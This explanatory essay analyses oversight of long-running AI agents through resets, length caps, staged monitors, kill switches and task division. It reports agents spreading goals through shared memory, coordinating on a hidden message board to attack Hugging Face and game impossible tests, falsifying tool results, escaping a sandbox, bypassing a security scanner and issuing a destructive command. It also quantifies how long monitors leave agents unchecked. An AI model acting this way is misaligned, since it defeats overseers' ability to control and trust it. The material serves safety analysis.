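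Whether a goal spreads depends on how many other agents, on average, adopt it from each agent that has it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for infections *R*. In an invented example, one agent in 10,000 has the goal at first, and each round of episodes multiplies the number of agents with the goal by *R*. If *R* is 1.5, the share reaches about a third after 20 rounds, unless something slows the growth, because 1.5^20 is about 3,300. If *R* is 0.5, the goal dies out. Deleting the memory after every fifth round would keep the share below 8 in 10,000 even with *R* at 1.5. A developer can therefore contain the goal without stopping every transfer, by keeping *R* below 1 or deleting the memory before the goal spreads far.

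Several of Redwood's proposed countermeasures would do one or the other:

- **Less shared memory.** The developer can keep several separate memory stores, so that a goal in one can't reach agents that use another. It can run some agents without long-term memory, delete memories periodically, or go back to earlier versions of a model that it has kept training.
- **A monitor without the memories.** A copy of the model can watch the agent without access to the agent's memory store, so that it doesn't pick up the same goal. It may also miss bad actions that only make sense to someone who has read the memories, and it costs more to run.
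- **Inspection.** Memories stored as text are easier to check than numerical ones, though they may work less well and may still hide messages. The developer can look for entries that agents consult unusually often, or ask the model itself to look for signs of trouble. The model might not report a goal that it comes to share by reading about it.
- **Repeated audits.** The developer can repeat its alignment tests during deployment. This takes staff who may already be busy with the next model.

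Redwood expects that using the model to find problems, auditing throughout deployment and adding a monitor without memories could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability. It also calls the risk speculative, because it knew of no clear examples and was unsure what form long-term memory would take. The argument's weakest step is probably from reading a goal in a memory to adopting it. Agents read many goals in emails, web pages and other text, and mostly continue with their own tasks. A memory might have more influence because it seems to come from the agent itself, but that needs testing.

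### Files, shared services and other agents

Files normally outlast episodes, because coding agents do their work by changing files. Agents often open files that other agents wrote, as in the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, and most of this is ordinary collaboration. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one test run, an internal OpenAI model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and, without needing any memory of those agents, used it to give itself administrator access.

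Some of this state is outside the developer's control. The Next Web describes two months of edits to a public website, apparently made by AI agents exchanging tactics there. When moderators began to remove the material, backup pages appeared. The attribution to AI agents is based partly on the pattern of behaviour. If it is right, resetting every agent and deleting every internal file would not have removed what the agents had written on the site.

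The main counterexample to relying on resets and isolation is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood, found that about 1,200 of these agents had shared a message board they set up on an internal service meant for something else. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

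Most of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The message board let projects continue after individual agents stopped. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. Some agents also left programs running that sent information to the board after their own runs ended. A reviewer who looked at each run in isolation would have missed most of what mattered, including why an agent was suddenly working on something unrelated to its task.

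Resets also happened during the incident, though not the planned kind that separates episodes. Occasionally an agent's computing environment reverted to an earlier state, for reasons the agents couldn't work out. According to Wijk and colleagues, this also reverted the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. Agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there so they could recover them later. The resets also deleted recent parts of the transcripts, which is partly why most transcripts were missing a little of what the agent had done. A developer who plans resets should therefore store the transcript where a reset can't change it. Otherwise, the reset may erase the evidence and leave the shared state intact.

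The amount of material also limited how useful it was to be able to read everything. The board held about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model access, but they still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents whose work was often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

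People also found the messages hard to understand without context, while other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same or similar models, with similar tasks, already share much of the context. This is a reason for some caution about the 8,300 bits of a handover note. That size limits how many different notes an agent could write, but a very short note may be enough to prompt a long chain of reasoning that the successor can complete by itself.

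Shorter runs might have helped. OpenAI says that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. Nobody knows why they stopped, but one would hope for the same effect from a cap on run length.

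However, a cap would have had to be very short to keep agents from using the board once it existed, because 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. Some agents with little budget left also agreed to run experiments for others that could ruin their own tasks but would produce information for everyone. With shorter episodes, a larger share of agents is near the end at any given time, and such agents may have less to lose. The agents that stopped on 12 July also left the board behind. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group rediscovered it and adopted the earlier agents' method for signing messages.

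Redwood's argument lacked an example, and the incident partly provides one. OpenAI says that agents adopting goals from one another was one of the patterns that contributed to it. In one case, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. But a few refused because they considered the attack unethical, and most of those who joined thought it would help with their original aim of passing the test. The agents mainly picked up a project and a set of working habits from one another. The incident provides little evidence about the spread of values that would guide agents in unrelated jobs, which is Redwood's concern.

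### What stays in the weights

Clearing the message board did not stop agents from using one. OpenAI traces the first note to 12 May, during training, when an agent asked others for a missing file. In early July the company rebuilt the affected service for security reasons, which happened to wipe the board. By 8 July agents had a new one. The agent that started the main board in July did not know that other agents had set one up a few hours earlier.

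OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. It believes the behaviour started because the model generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Often an agent first left a file for its own later use, and others came across it and realised they could reply. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, which is about the only reset that reaches a habit of this kind. (The company also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.)

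In this case the weights were fixed by the time the agents ran. Under continual learning, in which a developer keeps training a model while it is in use, the weights could carry information from one episode to the next. Redwood imagines a company that trains its model every few days on recent code, conversations and events. An agent could then influence its successors by writing something that ends up in the training data, and a reset would not remove that influence. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model, which would also lose useful learning. A reviewer can't read the weights like a note, but can read the training data and test how the model's behaviour has changed.

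Not all continual training works as memory. If training reinforces whatever work people rate highly, the agent has no simple way to send a particular message to a later version of itself. Redwood points out that the agent would have to behave strategically to earn the right ratings, perhaps together with other agents, and might still fail to pass on anything specific.

### The boxed myopic agent

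The agents in July left information for others even when they expected no benefit to their own task. An agent that valued only its reward in the current episode would have no reason to do this. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". "Myopic" means that the agent does not look beyond the episode.

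A sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever delivers it and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues' design is meant to prevent this by giving the agent nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has at most *m* steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer completes the episode before the door opens, giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step. At step *j*, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

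expected value of (*r*_*j* + *r*_(*j*+1) + … + *r*_(*m*−1))

where *r*_*j* is the reward at step *j* and the sum stops at the end of the episode. No information can leave the room before the door opens. By the time anything BoMAI said could affect the outside world, its rewards for that episode are final. Persuading the operator to go out and seize a power station would therefore earn it nothing.

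This explains why the episode has to end when the operator leaves. If it continued, the operator could do something outside on BoMAI's behalf, come back, and give a higher reward because of it, so BoMAI would have an incentive to influence the outside world.

The reasoning has a gap, because BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the world, which it has to learn from experience. It might come to believe that the reward that counts is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could alter later. That belief would fit everything BoMAI had observed as long as nobody had altered the number. To make such beliefs less likely, Cohen and colleagues multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory needed to simulate events during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward has to track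 the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. If it takes ten more units and β is ½, its initial probability is 1,024 times lower.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some early episodes, but less and less often. They also prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a "benign" hypothesis. In a benign hypothesis, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The paper offers only informal arguments about the time before BoMAI plans only with benign hypotheses.

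The proofs assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The safety result also assumes that hypotheses with unwanted outside influences need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Agents in use today differ from BoMAI in more basic ways. The shop's agent can send an email at step 12 and see the reply at step 30, so it affects the outside world long before its episode ends. BoMAI maximises the current episode's reward by design, whereas a language model's goals come from training and may extend beyond the episode, as with the agents in Carlsmith's account that gave up points for the next day's agent. The July agents also showed that a sandbox can have openings its builders don't know about,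 and that agents may try to falsify the records used to judge them.

BoMAI also differs from a reset agent in that it keeps the full history of its earlier episodes and learns from them. The argument for its safety doesn't require it to forget anything. A reset deletes what the agent knew but leaves its goals unchanged, so the agent may still want something to happen in a later episode and can act on that by writing to a file.

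Even if BoMAI worked as intended, that would not make its answers trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues note that it has an incentive to give the operator a convincing solution, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best case against a proposal, so that the operators become better judges over time. This depends on the operators remembering earlier episodes, and ideally keeping the transcripts.

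## Can regular checks on a long run replace a limit on its length?

Like the boundaries between short episodes, regular checks on a long run give people chances to stop it, but they don't make the agent start over. Their main weakness is delay, because the agent usually keeps going while a monitor reviews its actions, an alert goes out and somebody decides what to do. If each stage took as long as OpenAI's stated targets allow, an agent could continue for an hour and a half after its first suspicious action, which is longer than the hour one of OpenAI's models took to get out of its sandbox.

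### The model that kept trying

OpenAI built this model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Some staff then used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

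OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive world records cite it. The contest arguably gained from the leak, but if the model had posted customers' card numbers, stopping it a minute later would not have made them secret again.

Another case shows why approving single actions failed. OpenAI's model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way around it. Controls of this kind block forbidden actions and ask the user about sensitive ones, but they consider each action separately. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. The same was true when the online shop's agent refunded one complaint twice, but that agent had lost track of the case,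 whereas OpenAI's model deliberately worked around a safeguard.

However, the model wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner, so a monitor that read those passages would probably have caught it. A cap on episode length might not have helped, because a few such steps can fit into a short episode.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, including by training it to remember instructions in long runs. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session, after which the user decides whether the model may continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

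OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It rated all the missed actions as low severity, which seems too low for at least one of them. In that case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay, so the result partly reflects what the model did the second time.

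OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi counts the pause as good news but warns that patching one problem after another sets a company up for disaster later. This criticism applies most clearly to the new tests, which cover failures that somebody has already noticed. It applies less to the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session for a new kind of failure if it detects that something is wrong.

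### From checks at the end to checks along the way

OpenAI's earlier monitoring system, which it described in March 2026, read sessions only after they had ended, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) adds that the review came within 30 minutes of completion. The shop's six-minute tax fix would therefore have been reviewed within 36 minutes of starting, while a three-day run would have gone three days without review. With a monitor like this, only a cap on run length guarantees a check by a certain time.

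The newer system, which OpenAI presented on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), checks runs while they are in progress. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes while producing text. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still working out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the company also passes on a random 5% of the activity they did not flag.

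A model reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

An investigating agent takes over if the reviewer flags something. It can read the agent's full history, including text from before a compaction, and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

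For sensitive work, such as training runs and evaluations, an automated investigation follows. It compares the transcript with network logs, system records and information from earlier incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. These outside records help because some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool results in their own transcripts, which would mislead a reviewer who read only the transcript.

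Training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the model reviewer without the probes. For both, the reviewer runs at every compaction and at the end of each turn, when the agent stops and hands control back. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. Without such a maximum, the time between checks has no firm limit, because a turn can last for hours and compaction depends on how much text has accumulated. For example, an agent waiting two hours for a test to finish adds almost no text, so it may not trigger a check in that time.

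Compaction is a good time for a check because the agent is about to lose the details of what it did. But checking then means that the reviewer judges a long run roughly in segments. The investigating agent can connect events across the whole run, but it starts work only if a segment looks suspicious. If every segment looks normal, as with the two refunds, the investigation may never start.

The system is also expensive. In August, before OpenAI had published the full design, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing a model does to produce output) being monitored, with large differences between workloads. At that rate, a shop that paid $1,000 a month to run its agent would pay about $200 more to monitor it. Checking more often would raise the cost if the reviewer re-read earlier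 text each time.

A cheaper monitor may catch fewer cases. OpenAI found that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna. However, OpenAI had written the monitors' instructions with Sol in mind, and it did not publish the detection rates.

OpenAI lets training continue while the monitors investigate. It also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor. If it lowered the reward, the model might learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping, and OpenAI says it has observed this. Leaving the reward unchanged is a sensible precaution, but it means the agent can continue its misconduct during the investigation.

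### Stopping the agent

In November OpenAI announced a separate system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitor orders the job to stop, the software refuses further requests. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions so that it can handle many requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

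If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so a fault stops agents rather than letting them run unchecked. Control Room also does not depend on the code of each research project, which changes too often for safeguards placed there to be reliable.

Control Room only cuts off the model, though. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, other parts of the job may continue to run. This could matter if an agent has already started a program that can keep running without it, as some agents in the Hugging Face incident did. A cap that ends only the agent's own run would also leave such a program running.

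The 35 seconds also start only after a person or system decides to stop the job. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that were using an improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Being able to halt the job faster would not have changed that decision.

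### The unreviewed window

The unreviewed window is the longest time an agent can keep working after its first suspicious action, assuming that the next check detects the problem and people then decide to stop the run. It has four parts:

window = check interval + alert time + human decision time + halt time

The worst case includes the full interval between checks because the agent may start misbehaving just after a check. OpenAI has published a target or limit for each part of the worst case, and adding these gives an illustrative total.

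| Part of the window | OpenAI's figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Check interval | 30 minutes, planned maximum | 30 min |
| Alert time | 30 minutes, August target | 60 min |
| Human decision time | 30 minutes, after which staff should pause the activity unless they are sure of a false alarm | 90 min |
| Halt time | 35 seconds, maximum | 90 min 35 s |

OpenAI does not publish this total, and the figures come from three descriptions of a system that was changing. By October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, which would shorten the window to 75 minutes and 35 seconds.

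Suppose the long-running model had begun looking for a way out of its sandbox just after a check. The next check, 30 minutes later, detects the attempts. With the August target, staff receive the alert at 60 minutes, about when the model gets out. They order a halt at 90 minutes, and the model's output stops 35 seconds later. By then it has been outside the sandbox for about half an hour. With the faster October alert, it would have been outside for about 15 minutes.

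More frequent checks would not fully solve this. Even if a monitor detected the problem instantly, the other three parts could still take 60 minutes and 35 seconds. A quick decision can save as much time as continuous monitoring, without any extra reading.

An agent is equally likely to start at any point between two checks if it pays no attention to when they happen. Let *E* be the time it needs to do the damage, *I* the check interval, and *A*, *D* and *H* the times for the alert, the decision and the halt. If the first check after it starts detects the problem, then

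P(stopped in time) = (*E* − *A* − *D* − *H*)/*I*

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For an escape that takes one hour, with checks every 30 minutes and a halt time of 35 seconds, the chances are as follows.

| Alert time | Decision time | Chance of stopping the agent before it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 48% |
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 81% |
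| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

These chances are optimistic because they assume a perfect monitor. Every check that misses the problem delays detection by another 30 minutes, and a check one minute after the agent starts might find nothing suspicious yet.

Human decisions can take much longer than 30 minutes when nobody is on duty. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts can wake a responder at any hour only for the training of its most advanced models. Alerts for other work go out only during office hours, and those for internal Codex use are switched off. If office hours run from nine to six on weekdays, an alert raised at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours, and a 30-minute check interval adds little to that delay. The sum in the table doesn't apply to internal Codex use, because no alert prompts a human decision.

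OpenAI restricts the alerts because of false alarms, which add up over a long run. If checks ran every 30 minutes and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 76% of harmless three-day runs would set off at least one false alarm.

Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would also pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit how long the work continues after an alert at night or on a weekend, without anyone having to be awake, but a false alarm on Friday evening could leave a harmless run idle until Monday.

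OpenAI largely leaves the human decision to its customers. The version of its monitoring system that covers outside use of its most capable models can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, so a business whose agent runs overnight would need someone to respond to those alerts.

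### Timing in practice

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In July, the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after leaving it. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide after the alert, the agents would have stopped about an hour after escaping, more than 29 hours before the breach.

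This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay, and nobody has published an independent validation. The company had also strengthened its monitors in response to this incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. In July the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. Replaying what the agents did also cannot establish how people would have responded to the alert, and the staff who received the June alert let the evaluation continue.

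A real case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it improved containment.

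Those 18 minutes end when human review began, so they exclude the time taken to decide on and carry out the halt. The case also happened in the one kind of work for which OpenAI alerts people around the clock, so a similar breach elsewhere might have waited much longer for review. And one caught case is no measure of how many others the monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It is still expanding its tests of longer interactions.

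In both cases the alert came after the agent had left its environment. A delay of 15 or 30 minutes is short compared with the 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, but far too long to prevent a single upload. The right length for the window therefore depends on how fast an agent could do serious harm and whether anyone could undo it. Limiting what the agent can reach makes a long window less dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This helps as long as the restriction holds, which it did not in September.

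### Whether the work has to wait

A limit on length stops an agent even if no monitor has noticed a problem, while a check usually lets it continue unless something looks wrong. But the limit shortens the time that work can continue unreviewed only if the next episode has to wait for the review. If a new agent starts at once with the same files, it may continue what the first one began before the review is finished. A developer can also make an agent wait at each check until the monitor has cleared it, without ending the episode.

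The table uses OpenAI's targets and again assumes that the first review detects the problem. If the work pauses for each review, reviewers don't have to stop anything, so only the interval between reviews counts.

| Arrangement | Longest time the work can continue after the first suspicious action |
|---|---|
| Cap of 30 minutes, next episode waits for the review | 30 min |
| Cap of 30 minutes, next episode starts at once | 90 min 35 s |
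| Check every 30 minutes, agent waits for the result | 30 min |
| Check every 30 minutes, agent continues | 90 min 35 s |
| Cap of 8 hours, no earlier check, next episode waits | 8 hours |

Making the agent wait for each check lengthens the job. If a person needs ten minutes to review each half hour of work, the job takes a third longer. If a model needs one minute, the job takes about 3% longer. A developer could have a model approve each stretch of work and send only the uncertain cases to a person. The agent would then rarely wait long, if the model raised few false alarms.

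A check can replace a cap as a way of stopping an agent, but it does not replace the reset that can follow a cap. After a check, the agent continues with everything in its context, including any plan the monitor failed to recognise and anything it has learned about how the monitor reacts. A reset would have removed the misreading from the agent that wrongly extended its rule about Slack to security alerts, but after a successful check the agent would still have had it unless somebody corrected it.

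A long run has the advantage of keeping all its events in one record. An investigator who finds something odd on the third day can look for its origin in the events of the first. If the same work is split into 144 half-hour episodes, somebody has to record which ones belong together, and an instruction can change at each handover. Compaction doesn't remove the advantage of a single record as long as the system stores the original text.

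Neither regular checks nor a length limit is much use if reviewers can't recognise misconduct when they read it. The long-running model explained openly that it was getting around a scanner, but later models may reveal less. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's warning that, if later generations continued the trend, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Checking every five minutes instead of every 30 would not help if the text contained no sign of the problem. A limit would still end the run on time, but the reviewer would then approve the next episode.

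## Can long work be divided into episodes that are judged separately?

Reviewers can judge episodes separately if the pieces of work don't depend on one another. If later pieces build on earlier ones, a chain of short episodes amounts to one long trajectory, and a reviewer may approve every piece even though the combined result is unacceptable. Somebody then has to check how the pieces fit together, even if every episode is short.

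### What makes a task long

METR's contrast between a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems and debugging a complex system also applies to review. A thousand reviewers could divide the problems among themselves, but not the debugging steps.

*R-Horizon* (2025) combines separate short problems into one long task by adding dependencies between them. Suppose a model solves 95% of such problems. On ten separate problems, it averages 9.5 correct answers. If each problem needs the previous answer, the model gets through all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), although no single step is harder.

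Counting steps is a poor way to recognise a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long when its outcome depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from problems over many interactions. Its main example is a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes that made only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. If a cap on episode length had put those two changes into separate episodes, the reviewer of the message might have needed to know about the renaming to see the mistake. A high step count can also reflect failure more than difficulty, since repeated errors can stretch a job of 20 operations to 80.

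*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, distinguishes three ways to carry out such a task: in one context, across several contexts with the help of surrounding software, or across separate sessions. Capping episode length moves the task from the first arrangement to one of the others without making the task shorter.

### Ten bug fixes and one faulty checkout

Suppose the online shop has ten unrelated bugs, such as a broken image and a wrong shipping rate. Ten agents each get an identical copy of the code and a different bug report, and each returns a change and its test results. Nothing passes between the episodes. A reviewer can judge each fix from the report, the change and the tests, and can reject one without affecting the other nine.

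The fixes can still clash when the shop combines them. If one agent makes the checkout round the tax on each item and another makes the receipt round the tax on the whole order, the two totals may differ by a few cents. With ten fixes, nobody has to read all 45 pairs to find such clashes. The shop can run its full test suite on the combined code, and a programmer can look at the places where two fixes affect the same calculation.

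Now suppose the checkout occasionally charges a customer twice, and three agents work on it in turn.

1. The first agent finds that the shop repeats a payment request if the payment provider takes more than five seconds to answer. It raises the limit to 30 seconds, and double charges become rarer.
2. Orders now fail at busy times, because each waiting order occupies a database connection. The second agent lets orders skip the stock check when few connections are free.
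3. Customers now buy items that have sold out. The third agent adds an automatic refund and an apology.

Each agent dealt with the real problem it was given, but together their changes left a shop that takes money for goods it doesn't have and still charges twice when the provider needs more than 30 seconds. A better repair would have left the limit at five seconds and given each payment request a number, so that the provider could ignore repeats. The reviewer of the third episode would have needed to know why the first agent changed the limit to see this.

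| | Ten bug fixes | Faulty checkout |
|---|---|---|
| What the next episode needs | The original code and a new bug report | The changed code, the evidence so far, failed attempts and open assumptions |
| What the reviewer of one piece needs | The bug report, the change and the test results | Also the original goal and the reasons for earlier changes |
| Who checks the handover | Nobody, because there is none | A monitor that compares the note with the previous transcript |
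| Who checks the whole | A test program, then the programmer who combines the fixes | A person who compares all the changes with the original goal |
| What one bad piece can spoil | One fix | Everything that builds on it |

A short handover note has room for all of this, but knowing what to include is harder. The first agent had no reason to think that a waiting time would matter to the stock check. Having the system copy the original goal unchanged into every episode is safer than having each agent restate it. The person who checks the combined work should also do so before the changes go live, not only when the last agent reports success.

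### Safe pieces and an unsafe whole

No general method can guarantee that a combination is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly asks a computer to run a program and adds the output to its context. In this model, a run is unsafe if the agent ever requests a program from a dangerous class. The class includes every program that behaves identically to one of its members, however different the code looks.

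One of their constructions is an agent that runs a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* finishes, a dangerous program *q*. The agent is unsafe on a given input exactly when *p* finishes on that input. Predicting this for every input would mean solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Limits on context and running time do help in theory, because they leave only finitely many possibilities, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether an agent is safe. But Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient in all cases. They also conclude that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. For example, an agent that can read card numbers but can't send anything may be safe, and so may one that can send emails but can't read card numbers.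 If they share a folder, the pair is no longer safe.

These results are about perfectly predicting every possible agent. The shop's reviewer has an easier job, because after an episode the transcript shows which programs the agent actually ran, and most of them are ordinary. The result about combinations matters more in practice, because even a flawless review of each episode would not show whether the chain is safe.

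### Drexler's open agencies

The researcher Eric Drexler proposes dividing large projects among AI systems in a way that people can follow. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a collection of AI services, each doing particular tasks, could provide everything people want from a single superintelligent agent. In his later open agency model, Drexler describes how such a collection might carry out a big project:

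- **Planning.** People give a goal to several different models, which write alternative plans.
- **Selection.** Other models compare and criticise the plans, and help people choose one.
- **Action.** Separate agents carry out the steps as bounded tasks, with limits on time and budget.
- **Revision.** Independent monitors examine the results, and people and models revise the plan.

The plan has to be written down because other systems must act on it, and this also lets people inspect it. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that forms its plans internally, where they may in effect be secret. He accepts single agents for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, and recommends open agencies for projects like building a factory or developing a drug. The roles don't restrict how capable the models are, and one very capable model could fill any or all of them.

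A written plan would have helped with the faulty checkout. If it had included the rule that the shop must never sell what it doesn't have, the second agent's reviewer could have rejected the skipped stock check without reading the first transcript. But nobody could have planned the whole repair in advance, because each change revealed the next problem. The plan would have needed revising after every episode, so whoever reviewed the revisions would have had to follow the whole repair.

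### Agents with deliberate limits

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, builds on Drexler's idea but also proposes restricting what individual agents can do. In the bounded multi-agent systems it describes, developers limit each agent's information, tools, planning or memory. Each agent has something like a contract, which sets out the inputs it accepts, what it returns, the tools and data it may use, the resources it may consume and the records it must leave for an audit. Reviewers can then check each agent against its contract and inspect, log or interrupt the handovers between agents.

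Hyland and colleagues would never give one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted external communication at the same time. A cap on episode length does not enforce this rule, because three short episodes could each have one of these and pass their results on through files. The rule therefore has to cover the whole chain of episodes.

Hyland and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a diagram of specialised agents that together have every ability a task needs, but none at a dangerous level. They acknowledge that this may be too simple, because several limited abilities may be dangerous in combination. They also list as an open question how such a system should judge whether a task has been divided safely, which is a large gap because the whole approach relies on dividing tasks.

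The limits can also cause harm, because an agent that can't plan far ahead may make choices that are disastrous for a long task, much as the second agent did at the checkout. A coordinator that sees everything could prevent this, but if it also has unrestricted authority, it brings back the risks of a single powerful agent. Hyland and colleagues suggest using coordinators that have narrow mandates and check one another. This spreads out the power but makes it less likely that any one coordinator understands the whole job.

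### Could divided systems compete?

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that divided systems could compete with unified agents. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive. Many tasks also don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He expects that interfaces designed for people to understand would perform worse than ones AI systems learn for themselves. A service coordinating all the others might also need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

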